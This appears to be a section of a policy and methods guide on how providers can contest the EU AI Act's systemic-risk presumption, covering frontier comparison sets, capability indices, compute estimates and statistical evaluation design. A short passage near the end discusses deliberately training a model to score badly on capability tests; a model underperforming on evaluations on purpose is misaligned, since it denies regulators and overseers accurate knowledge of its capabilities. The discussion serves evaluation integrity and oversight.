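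- The *level* of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.
- The risk need only come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. This would bring in problems such as large-scale discrimination.

They would like a broader law but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk is correct for the Act as it stands. That reading fits Article 3(2), which defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. A risk that is high in absolute terms doesn't count as systemic if it is roughly the same in less advanced models.

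A provider's most substantial argument on the risk ground is probably that its model adds little to the danger that weaker models already pose. One way to show this is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the new model, others attempt it with an older one, and researchers compare how far each group gets. The comparison must be with less advanced models, because otherwise the provider of any model that merely matches the best could claim that it adds nothing to the danger its rivals already pose.

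The argument's obvious weakness is that a model matching the most advanced ones in general will usually also be better than older models at the tasks that make models dangerous. If a provider finds no difference, its model may not match the most advanced ones and so belong on the capability ground instead. The provider also has to run this comparison for each relevant kind of risk, and it can't run any study before the model is trained.

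### Using the Annex XIII criteria

The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether a model that doesn't meet the capability condition has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 52(2) doesn't require the Commission to apply these criteria to a rebuttal, but they show what the legislator thought relevant, and a provider can base arguments on them.

The number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the amount of compute, the modalities and the benchmark results bear mainly on capability. So do a model's autonomy and access to tools, which the European Commission says "can be decisive" when it designates a model. A provider might therefore point out that its model performs poorly when working alone or using tools. It shouldn't rely on the argument that it supplies no tools, because companies that build on the model can add them.

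The remaining criteria, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, concern the model's reach. They are the number of registered end-users and whether the model has a high impact on the internal market, which the Act presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Act doesn't presume a low impact below 10,000, so a provider with 4,000 such users can use that figure only to support an argument based on something else.

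The same number can hurt a provider that has a strong case on capability. Suppose Model X is well behind the most advanced models, but 25,000 European businesses register to use it. The Commission could accept that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and still designate it because of its reach. A provider should therefore go through Annex XIII before filing on the capability ground, and at least be ready to explain its user numbers.

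### What changed after the consultation

Notes based on the AI Office's April 2025 draft are out of date on this subject. The draft covers when to notify and what compute information to include, but not how to contest a classification as a model with systemic risk. The capability ground, the risk ground and the discussion of mitigations first appeared in the final text in July. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, likewise lists the procedure for contesting among the points the Commission expanded.

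The draft on which the Commission consulted the public from 22 April to 22 May 2025 had no wording on mitigations, so respondents could not criticise the exclusion in paragraph 40. A provider that challenges the paragraph can fairly point this out, though the omission doesn't make the paragraph invalid.

The draft contained a rebuttable presumption that a model which generates text or images is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 FLOP. The AI Office suggested that the provider of a model trained only on code, for example, might rebut this presumption because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final version raises the threshold to 10^23 FLOP, replaces the presumption with an "indicative criterion", and drops the coding example. A footnote specifies that text includes code. The provider of a large coding model should therefore expect the Commission to treat the model as general-purpose,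 and should prepare to contest the presumption of systemic risk on the basis of the model's capabilities instead.

### Which ground suits which facts

A provider can argue both grounds in the same notification, since Article 52(2) doesn't make it choose. It should first argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and then that the model presents no systemic risk even if the Commission finds that it has them. Opening with the risk argument may seem to concede the capabilities. If the risk argument is weak, the provider should leave it out, since a long section about safeguards may suggest that the model is dangerous.

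| Facts | Best choice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model is clearly behind the most advanced models on a broad range of tests | Capability ground | Explaining which characteristics hold it back |
| The model is behind overall but matches the best in one area, such as hacking | Capability ground, with some risk of failure | The Act doesn't specify how many capabilities must match |
| The model is behind, but more than 10,000 EU businesses use it | Capability ground | The Commission may designate it because of its reach |
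| The model leads in a narrow modality, such as video | Risk ground, after trying the capability ground | Harmful manipulation |
| The model matches the best, but the provider left dangerous material out of the training data | Risk ground | Other systemic risks remain, and users may supply the material |
| The model matches the best but adds little danger compared with weaker models | Risk ground | Showing this for each kind of systemic risk |
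| The model matches the best and has few users in the EU | Risk ground, with poor prospects | A single user can cause serious harm |
| The model matches the best and has strong safeguards | Accept the classification | The safeguards count under Article 55, not as a rebuttal |
| The model can competently do only one narrow kind of task | Argue that it isn't general-purpose | Showing that it lacks broader abilities |

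## Deciding which models count as the most advanced

To rebut the presumption on capability grounds, a provider has to show that its model doesn't "match or exceed" the most advanced models. The Act doesn't specify which models those are, so the provider must first decide. The European Commission rejects a fixed standard and expects it to change as capabilities grow and risks evolve (paragraph 38 of the guidelines). It judges whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification (paragraph 39).

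That date matters for a provider that notifies before training, as the provider of the invented Model X does. Suppose it expects its model to be six months behind the frontier, the best performance that any model has reached, when training ends in late June. The same model would be only two and a half months behind the frontier of mid-March, when the provider notifies. Judging at notification therefore works against a provider that notifies early. The provider could answer that paragraph 34 lets it argue that its model "will not have" high-impact capabilities, and that a future model should be compared with its future rivals. The Commission hasn't addressed this point, so the provider should report both gaps.

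### One leader or a leading group

The wording suggests that the most advanced models are a group, not just the single best model. Article 3(64) refers to "models" in the plural, and the Commission asks whether a model is "amongst" them. If only the best model counted, every other provider could rebut the presumption with a slightly less capable model, yet the legislator expected rebuttals to succeed only exceptionally.

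Whether the rebuttal succeeds then depends on how many models are in the group. A model that matches the weakest member matches one of the most advanced models, so adding a weaker model to the group makes the rebuttal harder. A provider will therefore be tempted to keep the list short, and the Commission will recognise that motive. It is safer to choose a group so broad that the Commission has no models to add, and to show that the provider's model is well behind the weakest member.

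### Models sold elsewhere and models not yet released

The definition of high-impact capabilities has no territorial limit, whereas the definition of systemic risk refers to the EU market. On a natural reading, a model sold only in the United States or China still counts among the most advanced models. One practical objection is that the AI Office may struggle to test a model that nobody offers in the EU. Providers will usually want to include such models, because a stronger foreign model raises the threshold for high-impact capabilities and makes it easier to show that their own model falls below it. However, a rebuttal is weak if it works only when a foreign model is included.

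Unreleased models are harder to classify. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts of its models' progress that include three internal models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Its capabilities are arguably now "recorded", the word used in Article 3(64).

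But that article compares a model with other general-purpose AI models, and an internal model used only for research may not count as one, so it may fall outside the comparison. The evidence is also thin, because outsiders can see the results a company publishes but can't test the model. A provider should leave unreleased models out of the comparison and mention them separately as a sign of where the frontier may be by the time its own model is ready. A model that a company supplies only to selected customers is different, because it is already on the market.

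### What the capability indices measure

A single benchmark is a poor way to rank models, because the best ones soon score close to 100% and the differences disappear. Composite indices get around this by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. They estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both.

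On their scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. The researchers looked for a break in the trend and found one in April 2024, with the frontier rising 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after.

The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first.

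A provider that cites the index should know its limits:

- Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a model's score can shift when new results for other models arrive. The provider should save the version it used and give the date.
- A model needs results on at least four benchmarks before it gets a score. Ho and colleagues published their code, so a provider can place its own model on a scale of this kind, but it needs test results first.
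- Some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. The true gap to closed models may then be larger than the index shows. (This helps Model X's provider in theory, but it would have to argue that its own scores are too flattering.)
- The points have no meaning outside the index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as the price of combining so many benchmarks.

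The research organisation METR's "time horizon" measure gives the points a rough meaning. It is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time those tasks take people. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a gap of 16 points would be about three doublings. That relationship may have changed since, so it should only illustrate a gap that the provider has established in other ways.

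The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the index's four highest-ranked models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. The index uses a different scale from Epoch's, so a provider can't subtract a score on one from a score on the other. The two do seem to agree on broad comparisons. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, repeated its analysis with the Artificial Analysis index in place of Epoch's, and two of its results kept the same direction. This gives a provider some reason to trust the indices on which model is ahead, but not on the size of the lead. A provider should report both indices and explain any disagreement.

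### How many months a model trails

A model's lag behind the frontier is easier to explain to an official in months than in index points. The usual method is to find when the frontier first reached the model's current score and count the time since. Using this method, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

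How far open models trail closed ones depends a good deal on the test. Mozilla puts Epoch's average gap at eight points, or about four months, and gets 4.4 months from its own fit to METR's data. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

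Trends in these gaps are even less reliable than the gaps themselves. In *Prediction*, a company blog post from June 2026, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on the main Artificial Analysis index and projected that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. Dborin wasn't entirely serious about the date, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka still measured a gap of 93 days.

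Converting points into months by division can also give the wrong answer, because the frontier moves in jumps as companies release new models. Eight points in four months is two points a month. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and the top score in October 2026 was slightly above 166, so over that longer period the frontier rose by a little over one point a month. At that rate, eight points would take six months or more. A provider should therefore take the date from the record of scores instead of dividing by an average.

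| Measure | What it captures | Figure from late 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability inferred from many benchmarks | Gemini 4 Argon at 166, just below the top (October) | Scores shift when Epoch AI refits the index |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | General capability on one firm's set of tests | Top four models closed, next four open (September) | The gap depends on which of the firm's tests one uses |
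| Days behind the frontier | Time since the best closed models had the same score | Kimi K3.1 Pro 93, Ergo 177 (December) | A new release can change it overnight |
| Months behind in cybersecurity | The same for one dangerous skill | Six to seven for the best open model (October) | One domain only |

### How far behind is far enough

Neither the Act nor the Commission gives a figure for how close a model must be to "match" the most advanced ones. A model that scores slightly lower than its rivals doesn't strictly match them, but a difference smaller than the measurement error doesn't show a real gap in capability. The spread among the leaders is a better guide. If the ten best models are within about four months of each other, a model four months behind the best one is still among the leaders.

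On that basis, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is three months behind, belongs in the leading group, and Ergo, which is six months behind, is near its edge. A provider whose model is less than six months behind probably shouldn't argue the capability ground. A gap of a year or more seems to make a serious case, and the strength of the case for gaps in between will depend on how consistent the results are across tests. These cut-offs are judgements, and the Commission could reasonably choose stricter ones.

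The comparison is with today's best models, so a model a year behind the frontier can lag and still be very capable. A model as good as the best of late 2025, for example, can do far more than any model that existed when the Act entered into force in August 2024. An official might object on these grounds, but the Commission can still designate a lagging model that it considers dangerous.

A model can also trail the best models overall but match them in one area. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155, and warns that highly specialised models can get a low general score despite being very capable in their own domain. Article 3(64) doesn't specify whether matching the best models in one domain is enough. According to the European Commission's page on Recital 111, tools for assessing high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors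 of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". The reference to generality favours comparing models across all domains, but the reference to systemic risk suggests that strong results matter more in some domains than in others.

A model that equals the best at translation could therefore still have a good case, but one that equals the best at breaking into computers has a very poor one. The general index can hide a model's strength in cybersecurity, because many tests in Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index don't count towards the general score. Model X's provider should report cybersecurity results separately, whatever the general score.

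### Compute as a sign of frontier status

The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold (paragraph 39), so Model X's provider would like to argue that 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is only slightly above it. That argument is persuasive only if the most advanced models used far more compute.

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP, and the number is almost certainly higher now. They can't all be among the most advanced, and models stay in the count however old they get. But this is a general objection to the threshold, so it is unlikely to help a provider under Article 52(2).

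Until recently, a provider could also point out that the leading models used far more compute than its own. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposed a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP, arguing that leading frontier models use roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If he is right, Model X used about a fortieth of the compute of its strongest rivals.

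Days later, Anthropic's chief science officer gave a very different figure, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic has since clarified that this figure includes training after the main run, and that many models used "considerably less".

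The statement covers "most" models and gives no figure for any single one. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on the post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guesses that some Opus models used less. It is unclear whether Anthropic counts compute the same way as the Commission, which includes private synthetic data. Outside counts may also wrongly include some models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models.

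Ho and colleagues' work allows a rough estimate of what the difference means. They model capability as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute in FLOP, b stands for the quality of the training methods, and k, the gain from more compute, averages 0.168 in the three families of Llama models for which they had enough data. With equally good methods, a model that used 10^26 FLOP should be ahead of Model X by 0.168 × ln(10^26 ÷ 2.3 × 10^25), or about 0.25 units. At 0.55 units a year, that is about five months. Against a model that used 10^27 FLOP, the gap would be 0.63 units, or about 14 months.

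These estimates are rough. Because k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families, the five months could be anywhere from four to six, and the 14 months anywhere from ten to seventeen. The data also come from older models. Even so, low compute alone could put Model X more than a year behind if Sacks is right about the leaders, but it explains less than half a year if the relevant rivals are like most of the 2026 Claude models.

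Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the argument from a small margin, because if some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the threshold compute, using 2.3 times the threshold is no longer good evidence that a model is far from the frontier. Progress in training methods weakens the argument further. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, though their range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. On their central estimate, training with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and today's best methods achieves the same capability as training with 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP did a year ago.

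Kaplan's article can still help a provider. If compute predicts capability badly, a model above the threshold may well be weak, and the Commission has more reason to look at the other evidence. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from the article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers after pretraining. The companies measure loss on different data, so one company's loss figures are not neatly comparable with the other's.

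This gives Model X's provider a better argument than the model's small margin. If the provider did very little reinforcement learning for reasoning, it can cite the Sonnet models as evidence that this stage adds many points.

### A comparison set for Model X

Suppose Model X's provider drew up its list in early December 2026. It could use these models:

| Model | Use in the comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
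| GPT-6.2 Astra | Leading group | OpenAI's newest released model |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Leading group | Anthropic's strongest released model |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Leading group | Shared the top of Epoch's index in October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Leading group | Brings in Google, with a score close to the top |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Leading group, lower edge | Only about three months behind, and anyone can test it |
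| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity only | Best open-weight model in that domain |
| Ergo | Outside the group, for reference | About six months behind |

The list includes two Anthropic models because the strongest one came out after the October ranking, and leaving out a recent leader would look selective. It excludes Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra because newer versions have replaced them. If an index has no score for GPT-6.2 Astra, the provider can use GPT-6 Astra's score and say so. The list also excludes Anthropic's internal November model for the reasons given above, but the provider should mention it.

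Including Kimi K3.1 Pro weakens the provider's case the most. Without it, the least capable model in the group would be a closed model near the very top, and Model X would seem further behind than it is. Including it also avoids comparing an open model only with closed ones. Ergo is included to show how Model X would compare if the Commission counted less capable models among the most advanced.

Suppose that Model X's forecast score on Epoch's index is 150, the same as GPT-5's. It would be at least 16 points behind each closed model on the list that has an October score. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so Model X would be about 16 months behind the frontier of December 2026. It would also be roughly a year behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is level with the frontier of about 1 September 2026, and about ten months behind Ergo. A gap of this size would give the provider a real case for rebutting the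 presumption.

If the leading models used around 10^26 FLOP, compute accounts for about five of the 16 months, and the provider has to attribute the other eleven to Model X's training data and methods. The provider should update the whole set of leading models shortly before it files in March, because one strong release over the winter could change which models belong in it.

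## Measuring a trained model against the most advanced ones

If training goes to plan, Model X will exist by the end of June, and its provider can then replace the forecasts in its March notification with measured scores. It should still choose the tests in March, because a careful evaluation takes longer than the two-week notification period. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers models already in the systemic-risk class, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. If the provider files its list of tests before it has any scores, nobody can accuse it of reporting only the results that suited it.

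The Commission's guidelines don't name any tests, but the Commission expects to specify tools and methods later, in supplementary rules known as delegated acts (paragraph 28). Until then, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It is one of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, so it doesn't represent the Commission's position. But the officials who judge a rebuttal may well know it, because the Commission took advice on the guidelines from the Centre's pool of outside experts (paragraph 11).

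### General tests that still separate the leaders

Hobbhahn and colleagues want tests that are widely accepted, general, public and cheap, with a rough limit of $1,000 and three days of one engineer's time. The tests must also not be saturated. They consider a test saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling.

Their choice of tests is now dated. It includes MMLU-Pro (exam questions with ten answer options), GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of the MATH problem set, HumanEval (short programming exercises), and subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, in which a model uses tools to complete software and machine-learning tasks. In data they collected in early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH. By late 2026, the best scores on the first four tests are probably close to the maximum.

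The one-point rule can also miss a saturated test. If the answer key contains errors, the best attainable score may be 94%, and the leading models will cluster at 93% without meeting the rule. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases. A provider can check whether models that differ clearly on other tests score almost the same on this one, which would mean it no longer separates them.

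Saturation usually hurts the provider because scores bunch too closely to show that its model is weaker. On a test that every recent model passes, Model X might score 96% and the leaders 98%, and the Commission could reasonably conclude that Model X matches them. A test that is far too hard has the same effect, with Model X on 1% and the leaders on 4%. The most useful tests are those on which the leaders get most items right but still miss a fair number.

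Three candidate tests come from *More compute, more capability* (2026), for which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran frontier models with unusually large compute budgets. They are Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software projects) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions). Scores on all three rose when the models had more compute, so the tests were not saturated. Newer models may now score near the maximum, so Model X's provider should first run the leading models on perhaps 50 items from each test and drop any test where they do. It should also keep at least four tests that count toward Epoch AI's index, the minimum for an index score.

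### Tests in the risk areas

General tests support the argument that a model is behind the most advanced ones, but the provider also needs results in the areas where a strong model could do the most harm. The four risks the Code specifies are a sensible list to work from, although a provider does not have to use it in a rebuttal.

| Risk in the Code | What a provider can test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
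| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Specialist knowledge and laboratory problem-solving; an uplift study if the scores are close | Testers need harmless stand-ins for classified or dangerous material |
| Cyber offence | "Capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a prepared system; longer attacks on simulated networks | The hardest tasks need very large budgets |
| Loss of control | Long tasks without supervision, including machine-learning research | Autonomy is only one ingredient of the risk |
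| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion over several turns of conversation with human participants | Studies with people are slow, and the results depend on who takes part |

The last row is the hardest to fill. In a Joint Research Centre study, Vanschoren proposes safety benchmarks as a complement to capability tests but describes the field as still developing. He suggests using both as triggers for assessing systemic risk, because a capability assessment alone may miss some harms. A provider without a good persuasion test should say so rather than substitute a benchmark that rewards refusals.

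Refusals also distort capability tests. A model that refuses a question about malware scores zero on it, and the Commission could object that the low score reflects a safeguard, which doesn't count in a rebuttal. Under the Code, testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Model X's provider can arrange that for its own model but not for closed rivals, which will refuse some questions and score too low. Model X will then look closer to them than it is. The provider should report how often each model refused and include open-weight rivals such as GLM-5.3, which it can fine-tune to stop refusing.

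### Running every model under the same conditions

In Hobbhahn and colleagues' protocol for question-and-answer tests, the model gets no worked examples in its prompt, writes out its reasoning, and runs at the same randomness setting each time. Testers average three runs, except on MMLU-Pro, where one is enough. For tasks with tools, every model gets a similar scaffold, the software that passes it instructions, tools and results. This scaffold would offer a command line, Python and a text editor. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't look for the best scaffold, because they only want to compare models.

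That reasoning works only if a plain scaffold holds all models back equally, and recent work gives reason to doubt it. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) ran five models through seven scaffolds on one software task. An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters completed it with 17,416 tokens under a scaffold called Tau. Under Codex, with a server of extra tools attached, the same model needed 2,418,828 tokens, 139 times as many, and 108 tool calls. With a cap of one million tokens, it would have passed under Tau and failed under Codex. This is an extreme pair from a single task, but it shows that the same cap can be much more restrictive under one scaffold than another.

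The problem gets worse when different teams test different models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds across five models on questions that require tools. It warns that comparing results from different teams mixes the quality of the model with the quality of the scaffold. Model X's provider therefore has to test the rival models itself, or pay one outside evaluator to test them all.

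Two rounds of testing would answer most objections. In one, every model uses the same plain scaffold. In the other, testers try to choose the scaffold and prompts that suit each model best. The Code requires evaluators to aim for this second standard by adapting compute, scaffolding and tools, and by fine-tuning and prompting the model. If Model X is far behind in both rounds, neither unequal scaffolds nor poorly chosen ones explain the gap.

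Companies update and withdraw their online models, so the comparison models available in March may be gone by July. The provider should therefore run the closed models in March, then run Model X and any new leading models in July with the same code. It should record the exact version of every model, the prompts, the full outputs and the dates.

### The size of the gap and its uncertainty

Suppose that Model X and its rivals take a general test of 500 items. Model X scores 62%, and the weakest model in the comparison set scores 81%. (All of Model X's results here are invented, and so are its rivals' scores.) The gap is 19 points. A different sample of 500 similar items would have given a somewhat different gap, so the provider needs an interval around it:

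gap ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. For the general test:

√( 0.81 × 0.19/500 + 0.62 × 0.38/500 ) = √0.000779 ≈ 0.028

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5.5 points either way, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 13.5 to 24.5 points. Even the lower end is a large gap, and the provider should base its argument on it. The provider can also express the gap as a lag in months, using the scores of older models tested under the same conditions.

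On a cyber test of 120 items, Model X scores 47% against 52% for the weakest rival. The same formula gives

1.96 × √( 0.52 × 0.48/120 + 0.47 × 0.53/120 ) ≈ 0.126

The gap is 5 points, with an interval from about −8 to 18, so Model X could be 18 points behind the leaders or 8 points ahead. The result doesn't show whether Model X trails the leaders in hacking or matches them. Since the provider bears the burden of proof, it can't use the result to rebut the presumption.

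A longer test narrows the interval, but slowly, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of items. To halve the interval, the provider needs four times as many:

| Items on the cyber test | Margin either way | Interval around a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12.6 points | −7.6 to 17.6 |
| 500 | 6.2 points | −1.2 to 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 0.6 to 9.4 |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 to 8.1 |

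If the true gap is 5 points, the provider needs nearly 1,600 items for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. About 770 items would put the lower end of the interval just above zero if the observed gap were again exactly 5 points, but the observed gap varies from sample to sample.

Even with 2,000 items, the provider might not rebut the presumption. It could prove that Model X is behind on hacking, but by no more than about 8 points, and the Commission could treat a model that close as matching the leaders. The provider has to show that the gap is large as well as real, and it should decide in March how large a gap it will call clear.

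Few people have 2,000 good hacking tasks. AISI's comparison of task length and compute used 78 of its own, which would give a margin of about 16 points either way for two models that each solve around half. Model X's provider has two cheaper ways to get more from a small test. One is to use harder and longer tasks, where the leaders may pull further ahead. The other is to compare the models item by item, because they all took the same test. The standard error of the gap is then

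√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

where b is the number of items that only the rival solved, c the number that only Model X solved, and n the number of items. Say that on the 120 items the rival alone solved 14 and Model X alone solved 8. The standard error is √21.7/120, or 3.9 points, and the interval runs from about −3 to 13 points. That is much narrower than before, although it still includes zero.

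If the provider runs the same 120 items ten times, it learns Model X's average on those items very precisely, but it still has only 120 items, so entering 1,200 in the formula would be wrong. AISI accounts for this by redrawing both tasks and runs at random 1,000 times and reporting how much the result varies.

### Weak elicitation and small budgets

A sceptical official will first suspect that Model X was tested badly, and the interval can't rule this out because it accounts only for chance. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools and fine-tuning. If it is weak, the model looks less capable than it is.

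*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) gives an idea of how much a scaffold can affect a model's score. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the experimenters varied only how much reasoning effort Opus put into writing them. With low effort, GPT-5.4-mini got 71.1% of its tasks right. As the effort increased, its accuracy rose to 79.3%, 80.7% and finally 85.6%. The difference of 14.5 points is about three quarters of Model X's gap on the general test, so a provider that put little effort into Model X's scaffold and used a polished one for its rivals could produce most of such a gap artificially. The results concern one small model, and the effect may differ for others.

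The token budget matters as much, and many evaluations limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. AISI found that raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved results by about 25% on the two software tests mentioned above. In its own suite of hacking tasks, around 8% were solved only when models had at least ten million tokens, and some needed 50 million. AISI and the security company Irregular had also concluded in an earlier post that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. On HealthBench, a medical test, extra tokens made no difference. AISI thinks they help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

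A low token limit hurts performance most on the longest tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An expert needs about 20 hours to break into one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

These findings can help Model X's provider because, according to AISI, newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the length of hacking tasks that the best models complete with 80% reliability rose from about two hours to 14 hours. If Model X behaves like an older model, a low limit for every model hides part of its disadvantage, so its provider benefits from a generous one. However, testing Model X and six rivals on 120 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task could take up to 42 billion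 tokens.

A provider that can pay for this should report how scores change with the token budget, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends. It can get most of that curve from a single long run if it records how many tokens each success took. If Model X's score has stopped rising while its rivals' scores are still climbing, the gap is at least as large as measured. However, the test set-up may prevent a model from using more compute, so a score that stops rising isn't always a sign of weakness.

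Hobbhahn and colleagues' table contains examples of failed tests. Among 33 models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came 31st, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it builds on, came fifth. They acknowledge that R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 80.5% on HumanEval but only 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. A score below chance, or a model that ranks near the top on one test and near the bottom on another, usually means that the set-up is broken, and someone should then read the raw outputs.

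The same mistake could have changed a legal result. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below an illustrative threshold of 65% on MMLU-Pro would take no further tests and would not count as having high-impact capabilities. R1 scored 49.9% in the faulty run, so its testing would have ended at the first stage. Neither Model X's provider nor the Commission should rely on a single low score.

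A provider may also get low scores on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider companies that train a model to do badly on the tests, or that test it half-heartedly. They think damage to the company's reputation would discourage both, and they propose that a regulator's score should prevail if the regulator gets a clearly better result with the same methods. Reputation is a weak safeguard if the company keeps the low scores in a confidential filing and advertises better performance. An official should compare the filing with the company's marketing, and a provider should do the same before it files.

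### Contaminated, selected and borrowed scores

Contamination occurs when the test questions or answers were in a model's training data. It weakens the provider's case if it raises Model X's score, and makes the gap look larger than it is if it raises the rivals' scores. The provider can detect it by retesting the models on rewritten questions or new ones of the same difficulty. If Model X dropped from 62% to 60% on a fresh version of the general test while its rival dropped from 81% to 70%, the real gap would be nearer to 10 points than to 19. Under the Code, developers should keep test data out of training and respect canary strings, which are unusual markers that help developers filter out test files. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also let the regulator keep a hidden set of questions.

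Choosing tests after seeing the results is misleading even when every score is correct. Suppose a provider compares its model with an equally good one on 20 independent tests. With 95% intervals, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one test will wrongly show the provider's model to be behind. An odd collection of tests that leaves out well-known ones without explanation is a sign of such selection. The list filed in March removes this suspicion, as long as the provider reports every test on it, including the inconclusive cyber result.

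Copying scores from vendors' announcements is free, but vendors choose their own test conditions. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the best results on MMLU-Pro come from elaborate set-ups, such as 32 worked examples in the prompt and the best of eight attempts. If the provider ran Model X once with a plain prompt and compared the result with such a figure, much of the gap would come from the set-up. Copied scores are still useful as a check. If the provider's own score for a rival falls far below the vendor's figure, the provider has probably tested that rival badly and underestimated the gap.

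### One strong domain behind a low average

To combine several tests into one figure, Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted mix of scores along which models differ most. For their 33 models and four tests, the result was

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

with each test score as a fraction. They used GPT-4o, at 0.99, as an example of a threshold. Once they adjusted for scale, the four tests counted almost equally, so a simple average would do nearly as well. Dropping any one test hardly changed the ranking.

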